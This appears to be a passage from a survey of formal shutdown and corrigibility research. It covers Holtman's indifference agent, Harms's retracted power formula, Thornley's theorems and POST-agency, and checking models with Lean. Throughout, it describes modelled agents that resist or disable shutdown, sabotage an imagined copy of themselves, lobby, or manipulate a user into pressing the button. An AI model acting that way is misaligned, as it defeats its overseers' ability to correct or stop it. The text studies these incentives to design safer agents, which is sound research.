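The new design also requires a constraint similar to C3. Changing the signals inside the agent's computer must not affect the rest of the world except through the agent's actions. A sensor that read those signals directly could violate the constraint, but one that measured perfectly matching signals inside the terminal would not. Holtman found this distinction difficult to express in ordinary language and said it raised doubts about whether anyone could build a physical agent that matched the model cleanly.

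There may also be a limit to what any form of indifference can achieve. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy two conditions. The first, which the post calls "weak indifference", seems necessary for an agent to be robustly indifferent to an event such as shutdown. The second requires sensible choices between actions that make the event equally likely. Holtman's agent seems to give up some of the second, since in step 6 it buys equipment it knows it will never use, even though the purchase doesn't affect when the people press the button. Soares and colleagues had noticed a similar drawback in Armstrong's version, which avoids one of their problems but can lead an agent to take bad gambles.

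It is also unclear how to give a trained system this kind of reward function. In the comments on the post announcing the 2019 work, one commenter argued that designers cannot reliably choose the goal a model learns. Holtman, in *New paper*, agreed that training might not preserve indifference exactly. He preferred to add the compensation to a finished agent. This is straightforward if the agent explicitly searches through actions and scores their outcomes, but he didn't know whether it could be done with a neural network. The commenter doubted that anyone could add it to a model too opaque to understand, and pointed out that the model could still behave dangerously during training.

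Holtman considers the technical problem of corrigibility mostly solved, even for highly advanced AI. *Corrigibility Transformation* disagrees, stating in its abstract that the existing literature does not specify goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. It proposes to make nearly any goal corrigible by using predictions of the reward an agent would get if it could prevent updates at no cost. This predicted reward resembles the quantity V(R_N) in Holtman's formula, so the proposal still relies on estimating what the agent would earn without the change.

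### Which method found which error

Holtman does not always say how he first noticed a problem, so some entries below are inferences from how he presents it. "Reading" means working through the definitions on paper, without running a simulation or writing a formal proof.

| Error | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| The agent builds an arm to press the button after bad luck | Reading, and later runs reproduced it |
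| The agent gives up nothing to keep its machinery stoppable | Proof |
| The compensation is undefined when a press is certain | Probably writing the formula as a program |
| The agent gets a bonus of 36 or 40 for an early press | Running |
| The agent neglects equipment it needs after the press | Probably running |
| Pressing or disabling the button for free ties with leaving it alone | Reading, and later runs measured the effect |
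| An engine-building subagent need not be stoppable | Reading |
| The agent deletes its compensation for six cars | Running |
| The agent sabotages an imagined version of itself | Attempting a proof, and a later run confirmed it |
| The agent lobbies to delay an imagined attack | Probably running a richer model |

The errors that simulation revealed mostly depend on quantities, such as the size of a bonus or a bribe. They would be easy to overlook in the formulas, and in several cases the agent misbehaves over only part of the range that Holtman tested. Virtual self-sabotage depends on an action that nobody had thought to put into the model. Holtman found it because he needed an assumption to finish the proof and then looked for a way the agent could break it. An author can test any assumption in a shutdown theorem the same way, by asking whether the agent could make it false and, if so,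 adding the necessary action to the model and checking whether the agent takes it.

Holtman wrote the simulator, the model and the proofs himself, so a single misunderstanding could affect all three. He checked the simulator against failures that Soares and colleagues had already predicted, which gives it some independent support. But that check covers only the older formulas, and Holtman said it would be valuable for someone to rewrite the simulator and its scenarios from scratch.

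## Computing what an objective rewards: the error in Harms's power formula

Holtman's compensation formula subtracts one quantity from another, and the agent gains from virtual self-sabotage because that lowers the subtracted quantity. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a formula with a similar weakness and a much worse result. He proposed it as a definition of what a corrigible agent should maximise, not as a theorem, so there was no proof to check. But a program can expose the formula's error by listing every policy in a very small example and printing the one with the highest score.

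### Corrigibility as the only goal

In *0. CAST* (short for "corrigibility as singular target"), Harms (2024) argued that developers should aim for an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible. An agent that also wants to cure diseases has a reason to resist any correction that would slow the cures down, while an agent that works on cures only because its overseers asked does not. Harms also expected an almost corrigible agent to help its developers fix its remaining faults. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, applied the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI products, and described the goal as empowering designated people to guide, correct and control the AI.

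Soares and colleagues had split corrigibility into separate desiderata. Harms compares this to building an animal by growing each organ separately, and tried to define a single quantity instead. It rests on a measure of a person's power, by which he means how far their values shape the world through their actions:

power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

- x is the person's environment, including whatever the AI does.
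- v and v′ are two sets of values, drawn independently from a fixed distribution Q. Q favours simple values and ignores evidence about what the person actually wants. Otherwise the AI could raise the score by making people's values more random.
- d is the outcome if the person acts on v while everything else about them, such as their body language, reflects v′.
- d′ is the outcome if their action reflects v′ too.
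- v(d) and v(d′) are the worth of those outcomes according to v.

Harms gives the example of a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. The added term, E[v(d)], is 44.5. The subtracted term is 13.3, the average value she places on the three foods, so her power is about 31. If the servants always follow her orders, her power rises to about 57. If they ignore her orders and bring whatever her face shows she wants, she always gets her favourite, but her power is 0 because her orders make no difference.

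The full measure of corrigibility compares the person's power under the AI's policy with their power if the AI did nothing. To discourage brainwashing, it multiplies the difference by a number between 0 and 1 that falls the more the AI changes the person's values.

### Why the subtracted term looked harmless

Suppose that people's actions always reveal the values behind them, and that the AI can bring about any outcome it likes. Its policy is then a function f(w, u), where w is the person's actual values and u is the values their action reveals. The formula becomes

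power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))].

Harms expected an AI that maximises this to do what the person requests through their action. In the added term, the action reveals v, and the outcome is also scored by v, so obeying is best. In the subtracted term, the AI sees only v′, so it cannot work against v in particular. But he remarked in 2024 that the subtracted term was somewhat worrying and probably needed more thought.

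Harms retracted the formula in November 2025. The AI can compare w with u. If they differ, its choice affects only the added term, and obeying raises the score. If they match, the AI can raise the score by choosing an outcome that is bad under most possible values, because that makes the subtracted term very negative. The matching case also appears in the added term when v and v′ happen to be the same, but there the two terms cancel, so the harm never lowers the AI's score. In real life people's actions usually match their values, so the AI would usually choose a ruinous outcome.

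Harms found the error 17 months after publishing the formula, while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. He wrote that no other researcher who had read the work seemed to have noticed it, but that few people had scrutinised the mathematics. One reviewer of *0. CAST* admitted paying little attention to the formalism. Harms has since added a note to *0. CAST* saying that his "attempted formalism failed catastrophically."

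### All 81 policies

The smallest useful example has two equally likely sets of values, A and B, and three outcomes. In the shutdown case, A represents the values of someone who wants the agent off, and B those of someone who wants it to keep working.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 0 |
| Working | 0 | 1 |
| Ruin | −10 | −10 |

Pressing the shutdown button reveals A, and leaving it alone reveals B. A policy assigns one of three outcomes to each of four cases, so there are 3⁴ = 81 policies.

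```
Build a tiny instance      2 sets of values, 3 outcomes
          |
List every policy          81
          |
Score each one with the formula
          |
Sort by score
          |
Read the top policy -----> Would anyone want this agent?
                             No:  the formula is wrong
                             Yes: change the numbers and repeat
```

The values v and v′ can each be A or B, which gives four equally likely combinations. When v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel. The other two combinations leave

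score = ¼ × [A(f(B, A)) + B(f(A, B)) − A(f(B, B)) − B(f(A, A))],

where A(f(B, A)), for example, is the worth to A of what the AI does when someone with values B presses the button.

The obedient policy, which turns the agent off after a press and otherwise keeps it working, scores (1 + 1 − 0 − 0)/4 = 0.5. The highest-scoring policy obeys when actions and values differ but ruins the world when they match, and it scores (1 + 1 + 10 + 10)/4 = 5.5.

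| Rank | Wants it off, presses | Wants it working, doesn't press | Wants it working, presses | Wants it off, doesn't press | Score | Score without the subtracted term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruin | Ruin | Off | Working | 5.5 | −4.5 |
| 4 | Ruin | Ruin | Working | Off | 5 | −5 |
| 7 (tied) | Ruin | Ruin | Ruin | Working | 2.75 | −7.25 |
| 25 | Off | Working | Off | Working | 0.5 | 1 |

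The obedient policy ranks 25th. All 24 policies above it ruin the world in at least one of the two cases where the person acts on their own values, and four of them ruin it in three of the four cases. Only those two cases occur, because actions in this example always reveal the person's values, and the top policy ruins the world in both. The full measure of corrigibility gives the same ranking here, because the AI doesn't change anyone's values and the power the person would have if the AI did nothing is the same for every policy.

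Without the subtracted term, the formula scores the outcome in each of the four cases by the values that the action reveals. The obedient policy then scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1, the highest of the 81 policies, and the policy that scored highest with the term included now scores (1 + 1 − 10 − 10)/4 = −4.5.

The error doesn't depend on the number −10. If ruin is worth −r to both, the policy that ruins the world when actions match values scores (1 + r)/2, which is higher than the obedient policy's score for any r above 0. Human mistakes don't change the ranking either. If people press or fail to press by mistake with probability e, every score is multiplied by 1 − 2e, which is positive for any e below one half.

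But the example does need ruin as an outcome. With only "off" and "working" as outcomes, there are 16 policies, and the obedient one ranks first. An author who modelled only the button would have taken this as support for the formula. The list of outcomes should therefore include at least one that everybody hates, even if it seems unrelated to shutdown.

The number of policies grows quickly, reaching about 153 billion with only four sets of values and five outcomes. Because the score is a sum over separate cases, a program can still find the best policy by choosing the best outcome in each of the 16 cases, which takes only 80 evaluations. This shortcut fails if a choice in one case affects another. For a tiny example, listing every policy is better because it also shows which policies tie for first or come close.

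### Repairs

Harms's simplest repair is to drop the subtracted term. He had included it so that a score of zero would mean having no power, but little is lost without it. In Alice's case, the three kinds of servants would score 44.5, 70 and 13.3, which ranks them in the same order as before. The full measure also already has a zero point in its comparison with an AI that does nothing.

He still worries about what the repaired formula rewards when a person's wishes are unclear. Suppose people sometimes give no signal, whatever their values, and a fourth outcome, in which the AI gathers resources for later, is worth 0.6 to both A and B. The AI still obeys a clear signal. When there is no signal, "off" and "working" are each worth only 0.5 on average, so the AI gathers resources without being asked. Harms notes that the AI would also have a reason to help people express themselves clearly.

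His other repair keeps a subtracted term but draws a third set of values for it, so that what the AI reads from the person's body language has no connection with either their action or the values that judge the outcome. A reader suggested a formula that, in its simplest form, seems to amount to halving the subtracted term. The same 81 policies can test all of these versions:

| Version | Obedient policy | Ruin when actions match values | Top policy if ruin is worth −8 to A and −10 to B |
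|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 5.5 | Ruin when actions match values |
| No subtracted term | 1 | −4.5 | Obedient |
| Third set of values | 0.5 | 0.25 | Ruin whenever anyone presses the button |
| Subtracted term halved | 0.75 | 0.5 | Ruin when someone who wants the agent off presses the button |

All three repairs rank the obedient policy first when ruin is equally bad for A and B. Two of them no longer do so if one number is changed so that ruin is 2 units better for A than for B, while "off" is only 1 unit better for A than for B. In the cases where these two repairs fail, the score depends only on the difference between an outcome's value to A and its value to B, however bad the outcome is for both.

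Harms did not trust the version with a third set of values either, because it was more complicated and kept the minus sign. He discarded the formalism except as a cautionary tale, and now advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything that stands for a human's values.

Dropping the subtracted term also leaves in place some faults that Harms had pointed out in 2024. The factor that discourages brainwashing also discourages the AI from teaching someone the history of philosophy, since that might change their values. It can even stop the AI from protecting people against manipulation by others that would have happened had the AI done nothing. And if the measure averages over many periods, the AI may refuse to shut down when told to, because people in later periods might want its help. Evidence that they won't makes no difference, because Q ignores it. Harms suggested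 giving the present much more weight than the future, but did not work out a full solution.

Harms still thinks corrigibility is the right target, but the retraction made him less optimistic about reaching it. He had hoped that developers could improve an almost corrigible agent step by step. He now doubts that a small change to a model always means a small change in how corrigible it is, and he expects useful feedback to disappear as agents become more capable.

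Harms now manages a fund for corrigibility research. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (2026), he calls formal mathematics an extremely valuable way to test intuitions, but reports that almost none of the more than 100 applicants proposed any. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), he finds no huge leap in understanding in the past year's publications, and names the work on corrigibility transformations as perhaps the clearest advance.

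*Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026) lists a $20,000 grant to Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu to spend eight weeks on a new formalisation, with proofs checked in Lean. Harms is unsure whether they will succeed. Lean would also have accepted a correct proof about the 2024 formula, such as a proof that obedience scores above zero. Before proving anything, Wang and Liu could list the policies in a few tiny examples, each with at least one outcome that is terrible for everyone but slightly less terrible for some.

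## Searching for preferences that satisfy every axiom

Some results about shutdown concern only an agent's preferences, with no simulated world for it to act in. They start from axioms, conditions that seem reasonable for any useful agent, and derive that the agent will interfere with its shutdown button. A program can still test these results by listing every possible set of preferences over a few outcomes and checking each one against the axioms, just as it can list all 81 policies for Harms's formula.

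### Thornley's theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent has preferences over trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, and over lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories.

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent, any improvement to one option makes it prefer that one. If it has a preferential gap, some improvements still leave it with no preference. For example, someone torn between two careers might still be torn after one offers slightly more pay. Preferences without gaps are called complete.

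In the setting of the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and these actions change only the probability of a press. Thornley proves that an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without one, and to cause the press if it prefers what it expects with one. The proof has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
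- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It wants a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- It doesn't care about shifts of probability between things it is indifferent between.
- It doesn't mind tampering with the button as such.

This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about whether the button is pressed. The Second Theorem shows why such agents are rare. If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and it has no preference between X and Y, then it prefers anything better than X to Y as well. Thornley imagines an agent with such preferences that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in a short trajectory or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer at either length. Of the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory, there are at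 most six in which it can lack a preference between the two.

The Third Theorem covers cases where the agent must give something up to tamper with the button. Suppose an agent is modestly patient and would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1. If it gains nothing from a further step with no discoveries, it will also give up 50 facts at step 1 to prevent a shutdown at step 2. More patient agents will give up more.

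### Thirteen rankings

The smallest case of the Second Theorem has one short trajectory, S, and two long ones, L1 and L2, with L2 better than L1. The designer wants the agent to have no preference between S and either long trajectory. There are 13 complete and transitive rankings of three items, and five of them put L2 above L1:

- L2, then L1, then S
- L2, then L1 and S tied
- L2, then S, then L1
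- L2 and S tied, then L1
- S, then L2, then L1

None of the five ties S with both L1 and L2, so the requirements contradict each other. To see what happens without completeness, a program can go through all 64 ways of deciding whether the agent likes the first item at least as much as the second in each ordered pair of different items.

| Requirement | Transitive | Transitive and complete |
|---|---|---|
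| None | 29 | 13 |
| L2 is better than L1 | 8 | 5 |
| Also no preference between S and either long trajectory | 1 | 0 |

In the one remaining relation, the agent prefers L2 to L1 and has a preferential gap between S and each of them. Keeping completeness and dropping transitivity also leaves one relation, in which the agent is indifferent between S and each of the other two. But Thornley finds it hard to see how intransitive preferences would keep an agent from tampering with its button.

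The fact-discovering agent needs a slightly larger search. There are 8,989 complete and transitive rankings of its 12 trajectories that keep the short ones in order and the long ones in order. One of them ties each short trajectory with the long one that has the same number of facts, which leaves six pairs without a preference, and every other ranking leaves fewer. Without completeness, all 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory can be gaps.

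### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have exactly this pattern of preferences. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where length is the number of steps before shutdown. The surviving relation above is the smallest interesting example. The pattern is transitive for any number of trajectories, because all the trajectories in a chain of preferences have the same length.

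Thornley extends the idea to lotteries, because real agents choose between them. Two lotteries are same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, even if the probabilities differ. The agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. Thornley then argues for a condition called Neutrality: if one of two same-length lotteries is at least as good as the other at every length and better at some length, the agent chooses it, however likely each length is.

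In Thornley's example, an agent that makes paperclips can allow or resist shutdown:

| Action | Stopped early | Stopped later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because that yields one more paperclip at either length.

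In the three-action button model, the agent's choice depends on which lotteries count as same-length. At q = 0.5, working earns 2 or 12, depending on whether the human presses, and blocking always earns 11. Blocking rules out the short trajectory, so the two lotteries aren't same-length, and Thornley's agent would choose between them at random. Thornley answers that a competent agent never gives any length a probability of zero, because no later evidence could then change its mind. If blocking and pressing each fail 1% of the time, both actions earn 1 in a short trajectory and 11 in a long one, so the neutral agent works for every q strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who modelled blocking as certain to succeed would have concluded that the proposal fails.

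Neutrality does not stop an agent from resisting shutdown if resisting is profitable. If blocking earned 3 instead of 1 in period 1, it would be better at both lengths than working, and the neutral agent would always block. Thornley therefore assumes that resisting shutdown is costly. Holtman's indifferent agent had the same weakness.

### A contradiction among the new axioms

In the January 2026 version of the paper, Thornley derives Neutrality from a condition called ILPACS, short for "if lack of preference, against costly shifts". It says that an agent with no preference among several lotteries prefers not to give something up to make some of them more likely. For example, if a shop gives away ice cream and spins a wheel to pick the flavour, a customer with no preference among the flavours won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.

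Trying this condition on a few lotteries exposes a problem. Let A be a short trajectory with 10 paperclips, and let B be a coin toss between a short and a long trajectory, both with no paperclips. A and B are not same-length, so the agent has no preference between them. Now compare two mixtures:

- X gives A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9.
- Y gives a version of A with only 9 paperclips with probability 0.9, and B with probability 0.1.

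Under ILPACS, the agent prefers X to Y, because Y gives up a paperclip to make A more likely. Under Neutrality, it prefers Y to X. Both mixtures yield nothing if the trajectory is long. If it is short, X yields 10 paperclips with probability 2/11 and Y yields 9 with probability 18/19, so any useful agent would choose Y. Since Neutrality follows from ILPACS, the agent would have to prefer X to Y and also Y to X.

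The contradiction arises because A and B can both be short, so making A more likely also improves what the agent gets in a short trajectory. ILPACS doesn't account for this gain. The proof of Neutrality uses ILPACS only for lotteries that have no lengths in common, so the axiom can be restricted to those lotteries. An agent can then satisfy every axiom if it prefers one lottery to another exactly when both allow the same lengths and the first has at least as high an expected utility at every length and a higher one at some length.

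The July 2026 version aims at Neutrality+, a condition under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probability distribution over lengths. Such an agent can also rank actions that are better at one length and worse at another. The mixtures X and Y would quickly test the conditions that the new proof uses.

### From small cases to theorems

A search over three items proves something about larger sets only with a further argument. Such an argument exists for Arrow's theorem, a well-known result in social choice theory. The theorem rules out any method of combining the rankings of two or more voters over three or more options that meets a few conditions, including that no voter is a dictator. In *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, Tang and Lin (2009) used induction to reduce the theorem to two voters and three options, then checked that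 case by computer.

Geist and Endriss (2011), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, studied how to extend preferences over single objects to preferences over sets of objects. They proved that if axioms of a certain logical form contradict each other for one small number of objects, they also do so for every larger number. They then used a solver to search combinations of 20 axioms and found 84 impossibility theorems, some of them new.

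The search result for Thornley's Second Theorem extends to larger sets of trajectories without induction. If preferences over a large set are complete and transitive, so are the preferences over any part of it. An agent that met the designer's requirements over a million trajectories would therefore meet them over S, L1 and L2, which the search rules out. The same argument works for lotteries, because the theorem doesn't involve mixing them, so each one can be treated as a single item.

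The core of the Third Theorem also reduces to a small search. A patient agent ranks three trajectories in a fixed order, and a fourth trajectory ends in shutdown. The fourth can take seven places in the ranking, counting ties. In every one, the agent prefers the best of the three to shutdown, prefers shutdown to the worst, or both.

The First Theorem and the results about Neutrality are harder to reduce to a finite list of lotteries, because their conditions cover every mixture of lotteries and a finite list leaves most mixtures out. A solver given only A, the version with 9 paperclips and B would miss the contradiction in ILPACS, which appears only when X and Y are also on the list. A contradiction on a finite list is conclusive if the axioms are meant to cover every lottery on it. But preferences that satisfy the axioms on a finite list may have no consistent extension to all lotteries,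 so someone has to define the full relation and prove that it satisfies the axioms.

### Money pumps and the safety tax

The three trajectories can illustrate a long-standing objection to incomplete preferences. An agent that holds L2 may swap it for S, and then S for L1, since it has no preference in either case. It ends up with something worse than it started with. If it tosses a coin to decide each swap, this happens a quarter of the time. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such gaps in preferences make agents follow strictly dominated strategies. Sami Petersen disputed this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which gives theorems about when agents with gaps are safe from such losses. *There are no coherence theorems* adds that arguments of this kind need substantive assumptions about the agent, which may be false.

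An agent can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. After swapping L2 for S, it would refuse L1, as if it now preferred S to L1. Critics worry that these refusals gradually fill the gaps in the agent's preferences until it behaves like one with complete preferences, which might include a preference about its button. Petersen called this "trammelling". It is less clear whether trammelling would affect an agent with Thornley's particular gaps, and testing this in a simulation would require including the agent's memory.

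Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the proposal has a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes training reinforcement-learning agents and language models to satisfy POST. In small grid worlds, the trained agents chose between game lengths at random and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length. Thorstad points out that they could often have collected more by always choosing the longer game, and that a grid-world designer can make this loss as large as they like.

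Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay tax, whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley replies to a similar example that such reasoning fails only for people who prefer one of the two situations to the other. The taxpayer prefers to stay out of jail, but the neutral agent doesn't prefer a longer trajectory. This answers the charge that the agent reasons badly, but its operators may still be worse off, since a neutral agent would not give up one paperclip to avoid a breakdown that would prevent it from making a thousand more.

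Thorstad also doubts that the First Theorem shows that shutdown is difficult in the cases that matter most. The theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A shutdown request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and an agent that cares about human preferences may also mind ignoring the request, which would violate the last of the theorem's six conditions. But Carey's robots with a sign error show that a request does not help if the agent draws the wrong conclusion from it. Thornley doubts that anyone can yet train a dislike of tampering that is certain to be general and strong enough. Thorstad thinks this matters only if the agent is already inclined to cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop, which needs a separate argument.

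### Turner's three letters

In *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) found a contradiction in a different definition of corrigibility, in which an agent lets people replace its policy and has no incentive to manipulate them. VNM refers to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms characterise agents that maximise expected utility.

The agent starts in the middle of three places, A, B and C, and its reward depends only on where it is after ten steps. It can disable correction at the start and then move freely. If it doesn't, people correct it by giving it a new policy, which takes it to a place they have chosen. The agent is weakly corrigible if at least one optimal policy allows the correction, and strictly corrigible if every optimal policy does.

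If the reward depends only on the place, the same 13 rankings cover every case:

| Requirement | Rankings that meet it |
|---|---|
| Weakly corrigible when people choose A | 6 |
| Weakly corrigible whichever place they choose | 1 |
| Strictly corrigible when people choose A | 0 |

The only ranking in the middle row ties all three places, so the agent has no goal. Strict corrigibility is impossible because an agent that disables correction can still go to A. The reward could instead depend on whether people corrected the agent, with every corrected outcome better than every uncorrected one. The agent would then be strictly corrigible, but if people weren't going to correct it, it would have a reason to manipulate them into doing so.

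Turner had shown this for only one environment, so chose a cautious title. A commenter argued that the proof depends on rewarding only the final state. Turner accepted that a utility function over whole action histories could mostly solve the problem by penalising the disabling action, but thought this "hacky". Manipulation could also still tie for best. Turner has since called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, because trained systems do not simply maximise their reward functions.

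### Three definitions of a safe agent

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines shutdown instructability by three conditions on an agent and a particular human. H = 0 means the human requests shutdown, S = 0 means the agent and any subagents shut down, and U is the human's utility.

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If something forces a request to occur, the agent shuts down.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, it would be better than letting the agent continue.
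- Caution: E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down does no harm on average.

An agent that meets all three conditions benefits the human. Whenever shutdown would be better, the human asks for it and gets it. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutdown, which has an expected value of at least zero.

The "do" in the first condition also prevents an agent from satisfying it vacuously. In the button model at q = 0, an agent that would ignore a press passes an ordinary check but fails this condition, which forces an attempt. Carey and Everitt's weaker version requires obedience only to requests that actually occur, so this agent would pass it.

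Thorstad changes Thornley's requirements in three ways. They cover any request to shut down, whether or not it comes through a button. The agent may encourage people to make such a request, since this could be desirable if its actions would lead to catastrophe. And the requirements apply only in specified circumstances, which for arguments about existential risk are those where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Four simple agents separate the definitions, assuming a vigilant human and, except for the third agent, a harmless shutdown:

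| Agent | Thornley | Carey and Everitt | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, and obeys the button | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Works, then tricks the human into pressing | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Obeys, but runs a power grid that fails without it | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Ignores the button unless continuing would be catastrophic | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The second agent passes Carey and Everitt's test because a vigilant human may request shutdown more often than necessary. The third agent passes Thornley's and Thorstad's tests as long as it did not take over the grid to discourage people from pressing the shutdown button. A theorem about "shutdownable" agents could therefore be true under one definition and false under another. An author can use these four agents to find out which definition a theorem needs.

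Carey and Everitt describe another agent that is hard to classify by its results alone, a chatbot that manipulates its user into requesting the opposite of what they want and then does the opposite of what they request. It shuts down exactly when the user would be better off if it did, so it is what Carey and Everitt call shutdown aligned, but it is not obedient. If the user's values change so that they only want the chatbot to obey, its expected utility for them falls to −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent remains at least as good as shutdown under every change in the human's values that does not make the human less vigilant if and only if the agent is obedient and ensures vigilance.

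These conditions are easier to check in a small model than to build into an agent. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to all three, but vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function. Someone writing a model can specify that function, but the designer of a real agent usually doesn't know it, which is much of the reason for having a shutdown button.

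## Keeping the proof and the running model about the same thing

A running model supports a theorem only if both describe the same agent. Suppose an author proves that the agent in the three-action button model is off after every press it receives, but a separately written simulator counts every press the human attempts. At q = 0.5 the theorem holds vacuously because the agent receives no presses, yet the simulator prints a trace that seems to refute it. A simulator whose definition is laxer than the theorem's is worse, because it can seem to confirm a theorem it doesn't test.

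An author can prevent mismatches between the program and the proof by using one set of definitions for both. Otherwise, the author has to look for mismatches, either by running two versions on the same inputs and comparing their outputs (differential testing) or by checking recorded traces against the specification.

| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One set of definitions | Writing everything in a form that suits proofs and also runs | Errors in the shared definitions or the compiler |
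| Differential testing | Maintaining two versions and a generator of inputs | Inputs the generator never produces, and errors common to both versions |
| Trace checking | Recording runs and translating them into the specification's terms | Anything that did not happen in the recorded runs |

### One set of definitions

In Lean, a program and a theorem about the button model can share definitions like this:

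```
import Mathlib

inductive Act | work | block | press
  deriving Repr

def value (q : Rat) : Act → Rat
  | .work  => 2 + 10 * (1 - q)
  | .block => 11
  | .press => 1

def acts : List Act := [.work, .block, .press]

def optimal (q : Rat) : List Act :=
  acts.filter fun a => acts.all fun b => decide (value q b ≤ value q a)

#eval optimal (1/10)     -- work and block

theorem block_beats_work (q : Rat) (h : 1/10 < q) :
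    value q .work < value q .block := by
  simp only [value]; linarith
```

The `#eval` line runs the model at q = 0.1 and lists both tied actions. The theorem covers every q above 0.1. Both use the same `value`, so changing a reward changes the program and the theorem together.

`Rat` is Lean's type of exact fractions. If q were a real number, Lean would still accept the theorem but could not run `optimal`. Maximisation can cause the same problem. A mathematician would usually define the agent's best value as the least upper bound over all policies, which Lean cannot compute for an arbitrary set. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (Pegden, 2026) gives a similar example from combinatorics, a definition of the smallest number with a certain property. Lean can prove theorems about that number but has no instructions for finding it. If the list of actions is finite, a program can find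 the best one by comparing them all.

If a theorem is about real numbers, its author can keep it and add a short proof that the real and fractional versions give the same value whenever q is a fraction. Exact fractions also prevent the rounding that delayed the button press by a step in some traces from Holtman's first simulator. But fractions don't suit every model. The noisy human in the off-switch game allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), which is usually not a fraction, so the author would have to bound the probability between two fractions and check that the agent makes the same choice at both.

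Another program can find the optimal policy, and Lean can then check it. In *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), an analysis of a trading card game, a Python program generates candidate equilibria and Lean certifies them using exact fractions, so a bug in the Python code cannot introduce a false result. For a larger shutdown model, an outside program could compute a candidate V(s) for each state, and Lean would only need to check that these values satisfy the dynamic-programming equation.

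Even when the proof and the running model share definitions, a small gap remains, because Lean's proofs are about the definitions while a run uses code compiled from them. The card-game analysis checks its claims with a command that accepts the compiled program's answer as proof, so its theorems depend on Lean's compiler as well as its proof checker.

### Cedar's two versions

Amazon's permissions language, Cedar, is probably the best-documented case of differential testing against a proved model. Programmers use Cedar to write policies that permit or forbid actions, such as one that lets people edit documents they own. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote a simple model in Lean, proved properties of it, and wrote the production code separately in Rust.

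They had considered deploying code generated from Lean, which would have let them prove that the deployed program matched the model. But few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and engineers would have had to debug generated C code. They also considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but the available tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library.

| Component | Lean model (lines) | Lean proofs (lines) | Rust production code (lines) |
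|---|---|---|---|
| Custom sets and maps | 244 | 681 | – |
| Parser | – | – | 4,114 |
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

The authorizer decides whether to allow a request, and its proofs are short. One shows that the authorizer denies any request that a policy forbids. The validator checks policies before anyone uses them, and the proof that an accepted policy never causes a type error took 18 person-days, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*. Cedar needed custom sets and maps in Lean because the standard versions did not work with the recursive structure of its data.

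To compare the two versions, the team runs each kind of test for six hours a day, which produces millions of random inputs for most kinds. If policies, data and requests were generated independently, most policies would refer to things that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise the error-handling code. The main generator therefore starts with a schema, which lists the types of users, actions and documents. It then creates data that fits the schema, followed by policies and requests that refer to that data. A second generator allows type errors. The team had hoped to use only the second generator, because their testing tool favours inputs that reach new code, but the first found bugs faster.

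In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions produced by even the main generator were simply "true" or "false", although its tests reached every line of code. Such tests resemble vacuous passes, because a policy with one of these conditions tests almost nothing about how Cedar evaluates conditions. A new generator reduced the share of these conditions to 9.7%.

Testing found 21 bugs:

| Test | Bugs |
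|---|---|
| Rust and Lean authorizers agree | 6 |
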